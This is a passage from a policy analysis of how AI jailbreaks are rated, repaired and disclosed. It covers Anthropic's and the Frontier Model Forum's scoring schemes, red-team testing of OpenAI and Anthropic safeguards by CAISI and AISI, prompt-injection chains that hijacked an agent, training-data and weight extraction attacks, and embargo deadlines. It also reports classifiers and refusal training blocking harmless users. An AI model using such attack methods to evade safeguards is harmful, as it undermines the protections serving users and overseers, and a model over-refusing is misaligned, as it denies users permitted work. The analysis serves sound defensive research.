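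If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other three factors aren't scored. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, so an assessor may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another. A developer can still keep the rating down by choosing low scores before the calculation.

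A small disagreement about capability gain could move the Amazon jailbreak's rating by more than one level. If Anthropic's retests are right and weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. But if a second assessor decides that Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities slightly more reliably than the other models and scores capability gain as 1, the other three axes also count. The jailbreak would then get something for breadth because it worked on several vulnerabilities, and more for discoverability if attackers have learned how it works from the press coverage.

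### When other tools improve

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the first two of three imagined cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, so the capability gain is large. In the third, a model finds it today, when every security scanner detects it, so the gain is zero. The model does the same thing each time, but the rating falls because other tools have improved.

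Rating a jailbreak by comparing it with existing tools is sensible for deciding what to fix now, but the rating then needs a date and a list of the tools compared. Without them, an institute in another country couldn't tell whether a low rating from last year was a mistake or had been right at the time.

Choosing the comparison is harder than the Log4Shell example suggests, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists it as an open question. One difficulty is whether another developer's jailbroken model counts as an available tool. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports what it cost Gleave's organisation to find universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats,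 and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

If an attacker can get the same help from Grok for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 may add little. But a developer could then rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor because a competitor's safeguards are poor, and the competitor could do the same, leaving both models vulnerable. A coordinator could avoid this by rating how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with tools that don't need one, then separately noting which other models have the same weakness.

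### Whether the scores should be added

Adding scores from different axes can be justified if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. Suppose that one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. Two extra points then make it nine times as dangerous, and four make it 81 times. Adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the risks, which suits a scale whose levels are meant to rise exponentially. Zero capability gain needs its own rule because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing poses no danger, but its total would still include points for being easy to use and easy to find.

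The argument works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis, and Anthropic offers no evidence for that. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first gives an attacker expert-level help on a single target, after a lot of work. The second gives slight help with a few tasks and is moderately easy to find and use. Most developers would surely want to fix the first one sooner. An assessor can raise its level, but the scale's weights are wrong if such a plain case needs an exception.

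The axes also overlap. A short, simple prompt is easy to use and easy for someone else to find by accident, so its simplicity counts twice in the rating.

Discoverability creates a different problem for disclosure, because a jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted finder keeps it secret and the maximum once it is public. The total score is therefore lowest during an embargo, when the developer has the best chance to fix the jailbreak before attackers learn of it. A developer that fixes jailbreaks in order of total score could leave this one until someone leaks it. It would be safer to base the repair deadline on what the jailbreak would score if it were public, and to use the current score only to decide on emergency measures.

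### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the draft. The four axes have slightly different names and run from 0 to 3. The first two give a severity score and the other two a likelihood score, and the sum of these scores determines a rating from low to critical.

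A jailbreak gets the highest score for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well in a cyberattack as it would with no safeguards. It gets a 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign, and a 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it to run an automated attack with little effort. It gets a zero for ease of discovery if finding it took heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure.

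These descriptions are more exact than Anthropic's "many" tasks or "significant" acceleration. The Forum also treats capability gain as the most important axis, which sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. That should help with a jailbreak that gives expert-level help on one target, because its rating could not fall as low as that of a jailbreak that gives slight help with several. A zero means that developers should handle the jailbreak through ordinary security ratings and usage policies, not that they can ignore it.

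The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it is no broader than Anthropic's scale in that respect.

### Who does the scoring

Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how fast to respond to reports. It has promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks. A low rating could therefore mean that Anthropic fixes a jailbreak more slowly and doesn't tell the government about it.

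That gives Anthropic a lot of influence for a company rating its own product. It also designed the scale during a dispute in which it argued that the jailbreak was minor, and the scale's first rule supports that argument. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticises the company's ambition to set rules for the whole industry but agrees, on what it calls very limited knowledge, that the jailbreak was minor. This doesn't make the rule wrong, since CNAS, which was not defending a product, included the same comparison with existing tools in its proposal, as did the Forum in its draft.

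CNAS would have two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other developers' models and judge their severity. They would rate each jailbreak on how many subjects it works on, whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. The second criterion is a useful addition, because an attack that fails after one answer is much less useful to someone running an AI agent for hours. A government team could also compare models that competitors would never open to one another. But the US government was the other party to the Fable dispute, and a Chinese or European developer has little reason to accept its ratings.

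Resilient Cyber prefers an independent standards group, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author is one of its founding members. He also wants a rating to reflect where a model is running, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers. Where the model is running matters more when an outsider hijacks someone else's system than when attackers use an ordinary account to get help with their own plans.

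The developer will usually have to score first because it receives the report and knows its own safeguards. It could publish the score for each axis and the total, and let an outside evaluator score the same evidence separately. Readers could then see whether the two scorers disagreed about the model's output or about the tools attackers already have.

### Whether two evaluators would agree

Anthropic published its draft without a trial in which separate teams scored the same jailbreaks. Evaluators should agree most easily on ease of weaponisation, because they can count attempts, and on discoverability once a prompt is public. They are likely to find it hardest to agree on capability gain. One institute might compare a jailbroken model with free scanners and another with the best rival model, and they may also disagree about what would help an expert. To give the Forum's top score, an evaluator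 needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. Developers and a few government institutes can test that, but an academic with an ordinary account cannot.

0DIN, which pays researchers for AI flaws, takes a more mechanical approach in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 according to how many models they affect, how easily they can be adapted to other subjects, and how closely the answers match the harmful content requested. Software checks the answers for particular content, and researchers need to reach 70% on some tests to qualify for a bounty. Two people who submit the same answer should get nearly the same result, but an answer that repeats an encyclopaedia article could score well without helping an attacker. FAR.AI's dollar figures are also easy to compare but incomplete, because they measure the cost of finding a jailbreak and not the damage it could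 do.

The Forum could test its framework with fairly little work before the comment period ends. It could give several institutes the same 20 closed cases, with model outputs and a fixed list of comparison tools, and publish how often their ratings differed by more than one level. If the ratings often differed that much even with the same list, the problem would be the wording of the axes.

### Biology and chemistry

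Both industry drafts cover only cyberattacks. Discoverability would carry over to biological and chemical jailbreaks without much change, but the other axes would not.

An evaluator can check a software exploit by running it on an isolated computer. But checking whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon could require dangerous and possibly illegal laboratory work, so assessors would have to rely on expert judgement or safe substitute tasks. They would also need to change how they weigh who benefits, because Anthropic's scale gives most weight to help that is useful to experts, whereas a major worry in biology is that a model might let a person with little training do what only experts could do before.

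Breadth would also be misleading for biological jailbreaks. A cyber jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth because defenders can patch that vulnerability, but detailed help with a single biological weapon could be enough for a catastrophe. Ease of weaponisation would miss most of the difficulty of a biological attack, because it measures skill with language models, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials and work with them successfully.

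The comparison with existing tools causes the most trouble. Log4Shell became less dangerous partly because its discovery led to patches and scanners, but information about a weapon can become easier to find without defences improving to match. The capability gain from a jailbreak would then fall to zero while the danger from the information stayed the same or grew. The low rating might still be right for a developer choosing which safeguard to repair first, because the repair would deny attackers little. A health ministry deciding whether to prepare for an attack would need a separate measure of the danger.

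## Repairing a closed model after a report

Once a developer accepts that a jailbreak of its closed model is serious, it can respond in several ways. Developers rarely publish how long a repair took, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Change | Likely speed | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifiers | Hours to adjust a threshold, days or weeks to retrain | Harmful material that the classifier doesn't recognise | Blocked or interrupted work |
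| Refusal training | Usually weeks | Approaches unlike the training examples | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Product settings | Often a day or less | Weaknesses in the model or classifiers themselves | Usually little, unless the developer switches off a feature |
| Account enforcement | Minutes, once the developer has identified the account | Anyone who succeeds before detection or opens a new account | Mistaken suspensions |
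| Access limits | Days | Misuse by approved users | Identity checks, and exclusion of people who don't qualify |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Harmful answers already given | Everyone loses the model |

### What each change can do

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trains its input and output classifiers on synthetic examples. It can therefore add new examples after a report without waiting for real misuse. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. Their findings can lead to a repair or a ban, but by then the user may already have read the answer.

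OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, gives figures for how much such a system misses. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then reads them and blocks dangerous answers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the two stages together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The model's own refusal training might have stopped some of the roughly one in five cyber examples that they missed.

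Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer for a closer check. OpenAI has to train these separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ, so repairing Sol's classifiers does not automatically protect Terra. Luna, the cheapest of the three, doesn't have them.

Stricter classifiers interfere with ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users. OpenAI lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic made a similar compromise with the classifier it added to Fable 5.

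Refusal training changes the model itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one such repair to an AI agent that browses the web. After OpenAI's own testers found a new class of prompt injection attacks, the company released a version of the model trained to resist them and strengthened the safeguards around it. Training can generalise to requests that nobody has listed, but it is hard to make a model refuse more of the dangerous requests without also refusing more of the harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 1%. But Sol answered the most dangerous requests safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4's 96.1%. OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same request.

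Account enforcement relies on patterns of behaviour across many conversations. It works well with classifiers because an attacker who has to try many times leaves a record of blocked attempts. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, but will also trigger about 99 alerts. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. It calls this a coarse tool, since a security researcher doing legitimate work may look much like an attacker. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

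Access limits let a developer make the public model stricter while still giving some users the help it blocks. OpenAI runs "trusted access" programmes for verified security workers and life-science organisations, who can get answers that the public version blocks. These limits disadvantage people who can't prove who they are or who live in certain places. OpenAI is adding restrictions for "high-risk jurisdictions", so someone doing legitimate security work there may have to use a weaker model.

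Of these changes, only withdrawal reliably stops further use of the model, but the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 shows how much it harms everyone else.

### Two bugs that OpenAI fixed in a day

The fastest repair on record came from a test by CAISI, the US government institute. In July 2025 it looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that visits websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI studied the system before release and then attacked the released version.

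CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. It at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but then it combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The full chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

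The two vulnerabilities were conventional software bugs. An engineer can usually trace such a bug to a particular piece of code or setting, change it and confirm that the attack fails. The victim was also the user, so existing disclosure practice handles flaws of this kind well.

The hijacking part of the chain is harder to repair. OpenAI doesn't explain which part it changed, but removing either bug might have broken the chain while leaving the agent open to hijacking by other means. In a later post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI called prompt injection an "open challenge" that it expected to work on for years. The one-day repair is good evidence that a developer can quickly fix an ordinary bug in an AI product, but much weaker evidence that it can fix flaws in the model as quickly.

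### Three months of reports about biological safeguards

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI tested again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI sometimes built a special version of the system so that AISI could examine a problem more closely.

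AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected mistakes in how its systems applied its policies, or trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses.

The reports included configuration flaws that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. These resemble ordinary software bugs because the classifier could have been working perfectly without ever receiving the material. AISI found them by testing the whole product. An evaluator who tests only the model would miss this kind of flaw, and retraining the classifier would not fix it.

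OpenAI had to work on the classifier weaknesses repeatedly. It collected universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitoring system and used them to improve the system and measure the improvement. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finding one. That is reasonable for an attacker working from a single account, but less so for one who develops the jailbreak on another company's model and then finds that it transfers.

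### Blocking one prompt and removing the weakness

Because reworded versions of a blocked prompt may still work, a narrow repair can leave much of the weakness in place. Anthropic made both narrow and broad repairs while working with CAISI and AISI, which tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued to test its safeguards afterwards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses in its early classifiers. It also reports that when the institutes found a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection methods, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The paper doesn't give the number of reports or say how long either repair took.

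The institutes also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was effective and universal. A repair that makes a jailbreak less reliable may therefore leave an attacker with a version they can improve. The developer needs to know whether the repair removed the weakness or only made this version of the attack less effective.

A retest should start with the original prompts, repeated often enough to allow for randomness in the model's answers. It should then use variations of those prompts, preferably written by someone who did not work on the repair, because the engineers who did are likely to test the cases they had in mind when making it. It should also include similar but harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked every question about chemistry would pass the first two tests.

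Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a tester tries 50 variations chosen at random from a large collection and none works, as much as 6% of the collection could plausibly still work. The tester would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. An attacker also doesn't choose at random, and needs only one variation that works.

In its own testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. OpenAI reports the zero for this attack only. The result is strong evidence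 that the repairs worked against this jailbreak, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026

AISI's tests of two newer OpenAI models show how hard it is to get from the first kind of repair to the second. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version OpenAI provided for the retest had a configuration problem.

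OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers. For what AISI found, OpenAI said only that it had made changes. A second retest after release, on a correctly configured version, would have taken little work compared with the original testing, but OpenAI mentions no such test in its system card.

GPT-5.6 Sol went through several rounds of testing and repair before its general release in July. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

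OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only a single task, because a serious cyberattack by an AI agent takes dozens or hundreds of steps and the attacker has to get past the safeguards throughout. If a jailbreak succeeded on 90% of steps and each step were independent, it would complete 50 steps without being blocked only about once in 200 tries. AISI's jailbreaks kept working over long tasks, so this argument gives little reason to worry less about them.

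By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that AISI reported. It made a stronger claim about four private testing organisations, saying it had mitigated all their findings before launch. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI promised to continue the work. Each new round of testing in effect retested the safeguards as a whole, and they failed each time, even if the earlier prompts no longer worked.

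OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, which don't flatter its product. Its published accounts give the time taken, the kind of misuse and AISI's expectation of further jailbreaks, but not the prompts or the exact repairs. OpenAI kept details that might help attackers in an internal report. But the timing of publication matters too. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, and the safeguards section of that preview's system card doesn't include AISI's jailbreaks. They appear in the version of 9 July, when the model became broadly available.

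Earlier results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) make "within hours" seem less alarming. Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the institute had broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours between some models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold increase, probably from the same comparison. These gains covered only some subjects. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content still took about ten minutes.

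Davies also found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains in resistance to work on safeguards. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to fix a reported weakness just by being more capable.

A few hours of expert work still seems to be enough to defeat some of the best safeguards, since it took six hours for GPT-5.5 and seven hours in 2025. The two times are not a fair measure of progress, because the subjects and the evaluators' access may have differed.

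### Evaluators with privileged access

Few finders work under the conditions AISI had. For the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI let AISI read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and showed it in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In the 2025 work, OpenAI also provided versions of the model with some safeguards removed and switched off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic gave both institutes similar help, including classifier scores, details of its safeguards and, at critical times, daily contact with its staff.

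This access makes testing more efficient, but it means that we can't infer from AISI's times how long a criminal with an ordinary account would need. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the model is harder to break than AISI's times imply. But FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and meant its tests as a minimum standard, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*. A skilled attacker could go beyond public techniques. The difficulty for an outsider probably lies between the two results. AISI could narrow the range by having a second team of equal skill attack the same model through an ordinary account.

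The institutes' contacts also affected the repairs. CAISI could take its findings straight to people who understood ChatGPT Agent, so the one business day did not include time spent waiting for someone to read the report. AISI could explain a jailbreak in a meeting, see the proposed repair and attack it again. Independent researchers rarely have such contacts, so the published repair times and results are closer to a best case than to what most finders should expect.

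The publications also reflect a selection effect. The main accounts of the 2025 work come from the two companies whose products the institutes tested, and both took part voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its staff had in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does the same. A developer that ignored the reports it received would have little reason to write such a post, so we can't infer from these cases how often developers repair what evaluators find.

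The collaborations are still useful for finding flaws because privileged testers can find deep weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic sees public bounties as a complement because they bring in more reports, and more varied ones. But the public programmes could adopt more of the institutes' methods, especially the retest. An ordinary finder who tries many variations after a repair behaves like an attacker, so the account enforcement system may cut off their access before they finish. A developer could give the finder a temporary account that is exempt from automatic bans but keeps all the other safeguards on. The finder could then test the repair on the product the public uses, without needing to see how the classifiers work.

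## How long a finding should stay confidential

A developer may repair a closed model in a day or need several months, so a finder who agrees to stay silent needs to know when they can publish. A fixed embargo sets a publication date when the flaw is reported. The developer may still be slow to fix the flaw, but it can't delay publication past that date, so users will hear about the flaw by then.

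Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security holes in widely used software, chose fixed publication dates after its researchers had seen what happened without them. Before joining the team, they had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish. Project Zero (2019) describes the results as poor, with many fixes taking over six months and some flaws never fixed. With a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of the team's reported flaws in time, counting all reports up to July 2025. Better update systems probably explain some of that improvement, but the deadline also gave vendors less reason to wait.

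### Deadlines for software flaws

CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, a limit it has used since 2000. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later publication if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would speed up repairs. It also warns that if nobody publishes responsibly, frustrated finders will publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

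Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw, and from 2021 it waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that patches a flaw on day 47 and a team that publishes the details on day 77. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team normally published then, but it allowed up to 14 more days if a fix was about to arrive.

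Open-source projects have the shortest limit. Linux distributors and other projects prepare fixes together on private mailing lists, where an embargo can last at most 14 days (Dahlman, 2026, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The limit applies only once a flaw is disclosed to the lists. The finder may already have spent weeks working with the code's maintainers, so the flaw can stay secret for much longer than 14 days.

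### Shorter deadlines since November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero ended its 90+30 rule. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives three reasons, all related to language models. First, attackers find flaws faster, and different people are more likely to find the same flaw. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month protects nobody. Third, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and has no time to negotiate each disclosure date.

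Google Project Zero will now publish the details of a bug on day 90, whether or not it has been fixed. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If a vendor patches a bug on day 47, the details will at first stay secret longer than before, until day 90 instead of day 77. They will come out sooner than before only once the 60-day limit takes effect.

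Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. It had followed the 90-day standard and promised to pace its reports to what maintainers could absorb, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. From 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. OpenAI leaves the disclosure date open by default, reasoning that complex flaws may need longer cooperation, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

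| Who sets the limit | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner for active attacks, later for changes to standards |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | Up to 14 days' grace |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | Active attacks, details already public, vendor's request, rare hardware cases |
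| Open-source security lists | At most 14 days after the list hears of the flaw | None given by Dahlman |
| Anthropic, for flaws in others' software, from 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | Seven days for active attacks, more time for hard-to-update systems |
| OpenAI, for flaws in others' software | No default limit | May publish in the public interest |

Vendors would probably struggle to meet a deadline shorter than 90 days. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by 3 November. They resolved only 19 of these within 30 days, and 21 took more than 60. Vendors were working to a 90-day limit, so some of them could surely have gone faster. But six more reports had passed that limit without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

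Maintainers of open-source software have even less capacity. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629. Many of those reports were probably recent, but a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to work on patches. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Vendors also told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others.

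Only some of Project Zero's reasoning applies to jailbreaks of closed models. There is still a risk that someone else will find the same jailbreak. But when a developer changes a classifier on its own servers, attackers get no patch to study and users have nothing to install. The 30 days for patch adoption therefore have no real equivalent, except where customers can still choose an older version of the model.

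Anthropic's new limits don't generally apply to reports from outsiders, and its terms for technical flaws and biological jailbreaks still set no end date for secrecy. Jailbreaks differ enough from software bugs to justify different rules about prompts, but Anthropic could at least set a date for itself, since it gives volunteers 30 days.

### Two embargoes on AI flaws

Researchers have already used software-style embargoes for flaws in AI models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained personal information. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo that began with the report. The flaw therefore stayed private for 140 days, and OpenAI could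 not act on it for the first 50 because it had not been told.

Nasr and colleagues cited the time that had passed as their reason for publishing, and did not claim that OpenAI had repaired the model. In early December, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started warning users who tried the published method that they might be breaking its terms. This made the method harder to use, but the memorised text was still in the model, and the researchers had pointed out that blocking one extraction method would not remove the underlying weakness.

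The second embargo ended better. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response before the paper appeared in March 2024. The changes made the attack harder but did not rule out variants. The researchers asked OpenAI's permission before extracting the layer and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they left out the size of a newer model, which they had worked out by the same method.

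The outcomes probably differed more because of the flaws than because of the length of the embargoes. The layer leaked through information that the interface gave to customers, which a developer can restrict without retraining the model. Memorised text is part of the trained model, and if removing it means retraining, 90 days may be too short. But waiting longer would have left ChatGPT's users unaware that the model could reveal personal data.

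Carlini and colleagues also showed that a finder can publish a method and its results while withholding one sensitive number. But neither case involved instructions for a weapon, and publishing the full method would be much harder to defend in a case that did.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose a team working alone would find a particular jailbreak at a rate of *r* times a year. The chance that it hasn't found the jailbreak after *t* years is exp(−*rt*). If *n* other teams work independently at the same rate, these chances multiply, so the chance that at least one has found it is 1 − exp(−*nrt*).

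The table uses *r* = 0.2, so a single team would need five years on average. The rate is illustrative and doesn't come from data on jailbreaks.

| Embargo | One other team | Ten other teams | Fifty other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1% | 7% | 32% |
| 30 days | 2% | 15% | 56% |
| 45 days | 2% | 22% | 71% |
| 90 days | 5% | 39% | 92% |

A finder who wants to keep the risk of another team finding the same flaw below 10% can wait about 192 days if one other team is looking, but only 19 days if ten are. As more institutes, companies and independent researchers test the same few models, an embargo that used to be safe becomes too long, even if no team gets better at finding jailbreaks.

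Two studies of software flaws give much lower figures. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of attack tools and estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Both figures cover rediscovery by anybody, so they correspond to *nr* in the formula, not to the rate for one team. They imply a risk of roughly 1% to 5% over 90 days, which made the old deadline look fairly safe. The example with ten teams assumes that rediscovery is about ten times as fast as the higher estimate.

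Some flaws are now rediscovered much faster than that. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let people buy goods from an online store without paying. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported it in April 2026 and was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, or about one every four days. Anand chose the example to argue for shorter deadlines, and such a flaw is easy to recognise once someone looks. But in another of his cases, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, and outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

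Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. Some of that increase must come from people sending more reports of every kind, so a given flaw isn't necessarily 15 times as likely to have a second finder. But the increase suggests that estimates from 2017 are a poor guide for setting embargoes today.

The formula also assumes that teams find jailbreaks independently, which isn't true when they share methods. If ten evaluators run the same public tool, they may all find the same jailbreak in the same week, while one that the tool can't find may stay private for years. Suppose that half of all jailbreaks are easy, with a rate of 0.38 per team, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.02. The average is still 0.2. But a jailbreak that someone has just found is probably an easy one, so the chance that at least one of ten other teams finds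 it within 90 days is about 58%, not 39%.

How the finder discovered the jailbreak therefore helps in setting the date. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, wondered on a security mailing list whether to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Dahlman replied that a flaw found by a small model on a home computer is very different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without producing fixes any sooner. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A finder should assume that others already have a jailbreak as easy to find as FAR.AI's for Grok 4.5, but one that took a government institute weeks of privileged testing may stay private for longer.

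Rediscovery does no harm when a second institute finds the jailbreak and reports it to the developer, so the figures in the table overstate the danger if most of the teams are honest. Still, a second report is a sign that less careful people may also have the jailbreak. A coordinator that receives one should bring the publication date forward and tell the developer why.

Telling more developers also raises the risk of a leak. If eight companies receive a transferable jailbreak and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. CERT/CC shares with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. CERT/CC's practice is better for transferable jailbreaks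 because each developer has to change its own safeguards, but sharing a finding widely is a reason to keep the embargo short.

### A date, a repair or an early notice

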